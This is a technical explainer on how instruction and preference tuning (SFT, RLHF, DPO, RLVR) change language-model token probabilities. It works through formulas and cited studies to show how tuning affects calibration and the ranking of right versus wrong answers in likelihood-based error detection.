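# How instruction and preference tuning affect likelihood-based error detection

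## Judging an answer by its own probability

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and these probabilities show how likely the model was to produce the answer it gave. Likelihood-based error detection treats a low-probability answer as more likely to be wrong and flags it so that a person or a second system can check it. The method needs no outside source of facts and little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

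Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then tune it into a chat model (or "instruct model") that follows instructions. Most people use the chat model. Tuning concentrates probability on a small number of responses, and a chat model may well be overconfident, giving probabilities of around 0.99 to a set of answers of which only 70% are right. It could still give lower probabilities to wrong answers than to right ones, and error detection depends mostly on that difference. Researchers disagree about whether chat models show it.

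### Turning token probabilities into a score

For each candidate token $v$ the model computes a raw number, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is all the text so far and $V$ is the vocabulary.

Multiple-choice questions give the simplest score. The prompt asks for a letter, and the probability of the letter the model writes serves as its confidence. To find that letter, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, searched each response for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and took the probability at that token. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. If that also failed, they gave the response a confidence of zero and counted it as wrong. This makes the score look slightly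 better at detecting errors, but only weak models such as Falcon 7B had trouble with the format.

A free-text answer has many tokens, and each has its own probability. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, set out the standard treatment, at the time for machine translation and speech recognition. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

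$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a sequence probability of 0.36, the product of the three. In practice, people usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Sequence probability has an obvious flaw: it punishes length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. The usual remedy is the per-token mean:

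$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

Exponentiating this mean gives a typical probability per token, which is 0.9 for both answers above. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of that number. Dividing by length assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, as *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) makes explicit. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a sentence has nineteen routine tokens at 0.99 and an invented date, also one token, at 0.1, the typical probability per token is still 0.88.

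Both of these scores look only at the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy takes in the alternatives as well. At position $l$ it is

$$H_l=-\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid y_{<l},x)\log P(v\mid y_{<l},x)$$

and the usual score for an answer is the average of $H_l$ over its $L$ positions. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 98-to-2 split has 0.10. High entropy means low confidence, so the sign has to flip before anyone ranks answers by it.

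Predictive entropy applies the same idea to whole answers. The exact sum would run over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ answers of length $L$, so researchers draw $M$ samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$ from the model and average:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

Entropy over sampled answers measures uncertainty about a question, whereas sequence probability scores one particular answer. This entropy also counts differences in wording as uncertainty, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different sequences. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping samples with the same meaning before measuring the spread. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all the samples fall into one group. On those questions, the number of groups cannot help distinguish right answers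 from wrong ones.

Sampling is also useful for the many commercial models whose token probabilities are not released. For these models, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten answers per question, took the most common one and estimated its probability from the samples.

The choice among these formulas can matter less than the kind of question. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested four open chat models and GPT-4.1 on 539 factual questions with one correct answer each. They measured how much each score improves accuracy when a user rejects the least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ordering. Sequence probability, the per-token mean, token entropy and predictive entropy were all between 0.55 and 0.60. When the researchers reworded the questions so that any one of several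 answers would be correct ("name one of the two main factions"), the same scores dropped to roughly 0.37 to 0.43. A model that is asked to name a desert animal and knows six may divide its probability among them, so that each correct answer has a low probability. This limits error detection regardless of tuning.

### From base model to chat model

Tuning happens in stages, and developers sometimes release a checkpoint, the saved weights of the model, after each one.

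Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with example responses. In its narrow sense, "instruction tuning" refers to this stage.

Preference tuning uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Tian and colleagues point out that this objective trains the model to put probability on the preferred answer rather than to match how often each possible answer occurs.

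Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. The training increases the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human preferences to reward a model. For example, a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and gives the reward if they match. The reward does not depend on whether the model assigns sensible probabilities to its wrong answers.

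*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, applies SFT, preference tuning and RLVR in that order, with each stage starting from the previous checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same order. This order is conventional, but some models depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines released checkpoints of several models, including Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. This variation and the intermediate checkpoints help researchers see which stage changed the probabilities, whereas comparing a base model with the finished chat model shows only the combined effect of all the stages.

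### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a language model, the prediction could be the next token or the answer to a question. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns answers, and only semantic calibration bears directly on wrong answers.

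The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A perfect expected calibration error is zero, but researchers calculate it differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Plaut and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

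Discrimination is the ability of a score to put correct answers above incorrect ones. The scale plays no part in it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it, and the easiest way to compute it by hand is to count pairs. With $n_+$ correct answers, $n_-$ wrong ones and scores $s$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

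AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy with its sign reversed.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses between two options and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) give the reverse case in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.99 to a right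 one ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident.

Some published measures combine calibration and discrimination. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0). *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses it as the main metric because it combines both, but a worse Brier score after tuning doesn't show which of the two got worse. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. Unlike AUROC, it can rise simply because the model gets more questions right.

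A small example keeps the two apart. Suppose that a base model and two tuned models each answer five questions, three correctly and two incorrectly:

| Model | Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Tuned, order kept | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1 |
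| Tuned, one answer moved | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 4/6 |

The base model's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. In the second row, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.36, a severe loss of calibration, but the ordering is unchanged. The third row differs from the second only in one wrong answer, whose score rises from 0.95 to 0.98. That answer now outranks two of the correct ones, so only four of the six pairs of correct and wrong answers are in the right order. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67, while mean confidence rises by less than 0.01. Reordering is easier when all the scores fall in a narrow band, because a change of 0.03 that would not have affected the base model's ordering can now alter it.

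Five answers are too few for a meaningful ECE. With one bin, the base model scores 0 and the first tuned model 0.36. With ten equal-width bins, the base model scores 0.32, because each of its answers falls in a separate bin, where accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

### Temperature

Temperature is a positive number $T$ that flattens or sharpens a distribution. It divides every logit before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

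$$P_T(v\mid x)=\frac{P(v\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u\in V}P(u\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=2$ a split of 0.80 to 0.20 becomes 0.67 to 0.33, and at $T=0.5$ it becomes 0.94 to 0.06. Most people know temperature as a setting they adjust by hand to make generated text more or less varied.

Temperature scaling uses the same parameter, $T$, differently. Guo and colleagues chose the value of $T$ that gave the correct answers to held-out questions the highest likelihood (the lowest negative log-likelihood), then kept it fixed. Changing $T$ does not change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

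In the example, suppose that every question had two options. A temperature of 8 lowers the first tuned model's five confidences to between 0.58 and 0.64. This corrects their mean, which is now 0.60, and leaves the AUROC at 1. The same temperature lowers the other tuned model's mean to 0.61, but its AUROC stays at 4/6 because dividing by a constant cannot correct the misplaced answer's rank. With more than two options, temperature still preserves the order of the options within each question, but it can change the order of answers across questions, which is what AUROC measures.

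### What each loss costs

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a user can choose a threshold based only on acceptable risk, without labeling any answers. As Plaut and colleagues note, if the model answers only when its confidence exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the chance of a wrong answer is at most $\varepsilon$. Without calibration, this guarantee does not hold. A threshold of 0.55 accepts exactly the three correct answers of the base model above, but it accepts all five answers of either tuned model. A threshold of 0.955 would accept exactly the correct answers of the first tuned model, but finding that threshold requires checking some answers against the truth.

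Choosing a threshold may take only a few labelled examples. Plaut and colleagues chose theirs from 20 labelled questions. But each new use can require further adjustment. Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for every model and dataset, and argue that moving to a new domain calls for recalibration.

A loss of discrimination is worse, because it cannot be fixed with labels. In the last row of the table, any threshold that keeps all three correct answers also keeps the wrong one at 0.98, and any threshold strict enough to reject that answer also rejects two of the correct ones. If the scores carry no ranking information, the answers a user keeps are right no more often than the ones they reject, at any threshold.

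Researchers hold three views of what tuning does to these probabilities. The first is that tuning spoils them as an error signal. Supporters can cite Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the selective accuracy of Llama-2-70B's log probabilities. Plaut and colleagues took the second view in 2024 after testing 14 chat models, arguing that tuning distorts the scale of the probabilities but leaves their ranking largely usable. The third view is that the effect depends on the training objective, so "tuning" is too coarse a word for stages that reward a model for different things.

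## Why tuning concentrates probability, and when that changes the ranking

We can resolve part of the disagreement with algebra. Next-token training and reward training have different optimal solutions, and from the reward-training solution we can derive the conditions under which tuning would rank wrong answers above right ones.

### Matching frequencies and maximizing reward

Suppose that 70% of the texts with a given opening continue with one word and 30% with another. Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P$ over the words that actually follow. If the model gives the common word a probability of $p$ and the other word the rest, its loss is

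$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

The minimum is at $p=0.7$, where the loss is 0.61. A model that gave the common word 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, because it would give very little probability to the word that appears in the other 30% of texts. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general form of this result, which is that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the data and the model, up to a constant. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible base model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data.

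SFT uses the same loss, and Xie and colleagues argue that it favours calibration for the same reason. Their argument assumes representative data. If each SFT prompt has only one example response, that response's frequency is 100%, and long training pushes the model towards giving it that probability even when other responses would have been just as good. Frequencies in text are also a poor guide to truth. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that matched frequencies would assert it about half the time, which would be undesirable in a chat model.

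If scores replace the frequencies, with a reward of 1 for the common word and 0.9 for the other, the expected reward is $p+0.9(1-p)$, or $0.9+0.1p$, which rises until $p=1$. This objective contains no penalty for overconfidence, so a response with only a slightly higher reward ends up with all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to this expected-reward term. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but on this analysis the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse rather than removing it, and it needs careful tuning.

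### The optimum of KL-regularized RLHF

That penalty is part of standard RLHF. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint, and looks for a new distribution $\pi$ that maximizes, for each prompt $x$,

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the tuned model may otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers.

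*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating and rescaling gives

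$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, no other distribution gives the objective as high a value.

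The optimum is thus the reference model reweighted by reward. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the reference model multiplied by $\exp\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They mention 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$, and at that value a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two responses have equal rewards, their ratio is the same as under the reference model, however small $\beta$ is.

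So the KL term preserves variety only when $\beta$ is large enough relative to the differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce. When $\beta$ is low, a concentrated distribution is the correct solution to the training objective, and a better optimizer would only find it more reliably.

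### Comparing answers to different questions

Within one question, the formula is simple enough. Error detection, however, sets an answer to one question against an answer to another, and for that the logarithm is more useful:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Tuning shifts each answer's log-probability by $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ varies by question. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward for the question, weighted towards the responses with the highest reward. An answer gains probability if its reward is above this average and loses it if its reward is below.

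Adding the same amount to all the rewards for a question also adds it to $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the two cancel, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma. So if raters give higher scores to every answer on an easy topic than to any answer on a hard one, that shared difference doesn't affect the tuned model's probabilities. They depend only on how the rewards differ between answers to the same question.

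Take a correct answer to which the reference model gives 0.6 and a wrong answer to another question to which it gives 0.5. Suppose that the reward favours each of them over its alternatives by $2\beta$, with the alternatives all at zero. For the correct answer, $Z$ is $0.6e^2+0.4$, or 4.83, and its new probability is $0.6e^2/4.83=0.917$. The same calculation for the wrong answer gives 0.881. If raters like the wrong answer better and its lead is $3\beta$, it rises to 0.953:

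| Answer | Probability before | Lead in reward | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | $2\beta$ | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.917 |
| Wrong, same lead | 0.5 | $2\beta$ | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Wrong, larger lead | 0.5 | $3\beta$ | 0 | 3 | 0.953 |

The log-odds columns show why. When all the alternatives to an answer have the same reward, tuning raises the answer's log-odds by its reward lead over them divided by $\beta$. Equal leads raise both answers' log-odds by 2, which makes the model overconfident but doesn't change their order. The order flips when the wrong answer's lead exceeds the correct one's by more than $0.41\beta$, where 0.41 is the initial gap between their log-odds. If $\beta$ is small, a very small difference in what raters like is enough to flip the order.

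The second view, that tuning distorts the scale but keeps the ranking, therefore depends on the rewards. It holds if leads are similar from question to question, or if they vary but tend to be larger for correct answers. It fails if raters reward something unrelated to correctness, such as a confident tone, by amounts that vary between questions.

Reweighting can also improve the ranking. Suppose a reference model gives "Paris" a total probability of 0.9, split evenly over three phrasings, and gives 0.5 to a wrong answer to another question with only one natural phrasing. Sequence probability ranks the wrong answer higher, because each phrasing of "Paris" gets only 0.3. If tuning makes the model answer in a single word, "Paris" can receive the full 0.9 and rank above the wrong answer.

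Current chat models are clearly overconfident. Xie and colleagues tested five open models and found that confidence stays near zero where accuracy is low, then jumps to nearly one once accuracy passes a certain level. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.295 and an AUROC of 0.756, while Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.196 and an AUROC of 0.803. Both models' confidence scores still separate correct answers from incorrect ones much better than chance. But these results come from models that had already been tuned, so they don't show whether tuning made the ranking worse.

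### Sharpening can reorder answers by itself

Unequal rewards are not needed for the order to change. Suppose that the reward simply follows what the reference model already finds probable, with $r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$. This has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 and treats every question alike. It can still reverse two answers, as in these two questions with four options each:

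| Question | Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.948 |
| B | 3, 2, −10, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

Before sharpening, the top answer to question B has the higher probability. The remaining 0.289 in question A is split evenly among three other answers, at 0.096 each, while nearly all of the remaining 0.269 in question B belongs to one answer. Squaring shrinks three small probabilities much more than one large one, so the top answer to question A gains more probability.

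As the temperature falls, the ranking depends more on the gap between the two highest logits, which is 2 in question A and 1 in question B. Sharpening therefore improves the ranking if the answer to B is the wrong one, which may well be more likely because B's top two options are closer.

Anyone with the full set of logits can undo this kind of reordering by dividing them by 2. The reordering in the earlier example is harder to undo because each answer needs its own correction, based on rewards that the user of a chat model does not have.

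### How DPO moves probability

On paper, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and inserted it into the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

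$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios grows, and it puts no floor under either response. Say that both start at 0.2. If the preferred response drops to 0.02 and the rejected one to 0.0002, the preferred response has become 100 times as probable as the rejected one, and the loss is lower than before. The pair has also lost 0.38 of the total probability, which has to go to responses that no rater compared.

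Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the probability tends to go. Their "squeezing effect" follows from how the softmax responds when training pushes one response down. If training adjusted the logits directly, a step of size $\eta$ against the rejected token would lower that token's logit by $\eta(1-\pi(y^-))$ and raise every other logit $z_i$ by $\eta\pi_i$. The logits of already probable tokens therefore rise the most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a step of size 1 against the last one changes them to 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The top token gains 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, which were not part of the comparison, because the rejected token had only 0.01 to lose. Ren and Sutherland show that the effect is strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected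 response was already unlikely.

To test this, they trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference examples from each of two datasets, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected response and rephrasings of both all became less probable, although the rejected one fell faster. Meanwhile, the model assigned much more probability to its own first choices, whether or not they matched the preferred response. The average log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's top-ranked token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). This was faster than the preferred response had risen during SFT.

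These pairs were off-policy, meaning that humans or another model wrote the responses, so the rejected ones were often already unlikely. When Ren and Sutherland trained the model on both responses in each pair before preference tuning, the rejected ones became more likely and the squeezing weakened, as their explanation predicts. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that also take images, likewise finds the effect when the rejected response is an "easy negative". It attributes the effect to unregulated pressure against that response rather than to an inherent flaw in preference tuning.

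Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study the falling probability of preferred responses, which they call "likelihood displacement". Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time, containing a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest drop, averaged over ten runs:

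| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

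Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the tokens that gain probability mean much the same as the preferred token, and catastrophic when they mean something else. Displacement arises from how the model represents tokens. When tuning favors "No" over "Never", lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No", because their vectors are similar. The tokens that gain are those whose vectors align with the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. That subtraction may leave little of the meaning the two words share, so the probability of "Yes" can rise.

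The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of similar refusals. But DPO improves many models on ordinary benchmarks, so they infer that displacement is often harmless there.

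Even benign displacement can affect error detection. If three spellings of "yes" share the probability that one of them used to have, the spelling the model generates gets a lower score, although the total probability of "yes" has not changed. Catastrophic displacement is worse because it can give a high probability to an answer that contradicts the preferred one.

Displacement also varies across examples. Razin and colleagues sorted preference data by how similar the two responses were in the model's internal representation, then trained on subsets of 512 examples. Preferred responses in the most similar pairs lost the most log-probability, while those in the least similar pairs gained. Such uneven shifts could reorder answers across questions, but neither they nor Ren and Sutherland measured AUROC, so the size of that effect is unknown.

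These results also complicate Xie and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence after DPO, which is that DPO has to push preferred outputs towards overconfidence to separate them from rejected ones. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred outputs became less probable, and probability concentrated on whatever the model already ranked first. If that first choice is wrong, DPO can make it more probable even if no rater preferred it.

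### Why real training misses the optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the ideal solution, but nobody computes it for a large model because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm, as one approximate way to pursue the objective. PPO samples responses, scores them and updates the model in many small steps, and developers stop it long before it could explore the other possible responses. A response that is never sampled never receives a reward of its own, whatever probability the formula would assign to it.

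A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and a reward for valid outputs. Starting from eight random base models, KL-regularized training brought the share of valid outputs close to 1 while entropy fell towards 0. The researchers also fitted other bigram models to the intended target, and these came closer to it than the trained models did. One of these closer models produced valid outputs only 43% of the time, which shows how much validity a limited model may have to give up to keep the right spread of outputs. Large language models are far more flexible, so the gap may be much smaller for them.

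The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but in a real model all prompts share the same weights, so training on one question can change the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, the model gave increasing probability to the preferred response for one training question when they presented it as the answer to a different one. A wrong answer can therefore gain probability from training on an unrelated question, an effect the formula for $\pi^*$ leaves out. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends their framework to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to the same prompt against each other. In GRPO, the strength of each update varies from token to token, and the training responses change with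 every iteration.

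## The case that tuning spoils probability as an error signal

Suppose a base model and its chat version answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The base model assigns a probability above 0.8 to 60 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones, so accepting only those answers gives 95% accuracy. The chat model assigns a probability above 0.99 to 60 of its right answers, but also to 20 of its wrong ones. Accepting only those gives 75% accuracy, hardly better than the 70% from accepting every answer. A stricter threshold would help only if, among the answers above 0.99, the right ones tended to have higher probabilities than the wrong ones.

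In its strongest form, the view that tuning spoils probability as an error signal is a claim about discrimination, but much of the evidence people cite for it measures calibration.

### Early evidence from GPT-4 and Llama

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. OpenAI sorted the model's probabilities for all four answer letters on every question into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but according to the caption for the tuned model, "The post-training hurts calibration significantly."

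Tuning did not lower GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which OpenAI measured at 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. But the calibration plot includes the three letters the model did not choose on each question, whereas error detection uses only the probability of the letter it chose. The plot is also a weak guide to ranking. If accuracy rises from bin to bin, answers with higher probabilities are correct more often, but how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones depends on how many answers fall into each bin.

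*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison on open models. It paired Llama-1 with Vicuna, a chat model built on it, and Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks ranging from MMLU to detecting toxic comments. Every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model. At larger sizes, the chat models matched or exceeded the base models in accuracy but remained worse calibrated. In the 7B models, confidence rose at each stage of tuning, whether or not accuracy did.

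A somewhat later model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows the same pattern. In the MMLU calibration plots in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the base model is well calibrated and its post-trained versions are clearly overconfident.

### Training on the format and training on the answer

Some of the difference between base and chat models has nothing to do with which answer they favour. Without examples in the prompt, a base model often doesn't start its reply with a letter at all, so all four letters get low probabilities. He and colleagues separate the two parts:

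$$P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x,F)\,P(F\mid x)$$

Here $F$ is the format of the reply, such as starting with a letter. If a base model starts with a letter 30% of the time, and then chooses B 60% of the time, the probability of B is only 0.18. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model nearly always uses the right format, so the probability of B rises close to 0.6. This is why the base models in the tests were well calibrated with examples and underconfident without them. The chat models were overconfident in both cases.

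Ideally, tuning would change only the format of the answer, as examples in the prompt do. To test whether it could, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 13B to judge whether two questions are duplicates, with answers written as a letter in brackets, and then tested it on MMLU. When they computed the training loss only on the opening bracket, the tuned model without any examples had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model with five. When they computed the loss on the letter, or on the bracket and the letter, the model became overconfident.

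Training a model on which answer to give in one narrow task can make it overconfident on unrelated exam questions. This is good evidence that tuning causes the overconfidence. However, He and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept, because nobody has an equally simple way to separate format from content in free text.

How this affects the ranking is unclear. Confidence that spreads to unrelated questions may well rise by a similar amount on all of them, which would leave the order mostly intact. He et al. say that poor calibration makes it hard to distinguish true answers from hallucinated ones, but their main metrics, accuracy and ECE, don't measure ranking.

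### Confidence when the model is guessing

A model that has no idea of the answer should have nearly equal probabilities for all the options. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested whether this survives instruction tuning. They took concluding sentences from medical abstracts, along with paraphrases, and asked each model whether the sentence described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The Dolly-v2 models are instruction-tuned versions of Pythia, so there are two matched pairs:

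| Model | Accuracy | Mean entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.131 |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 0.363 |
| Pythia-12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.149 |
| Dolly-v2-12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.564 |

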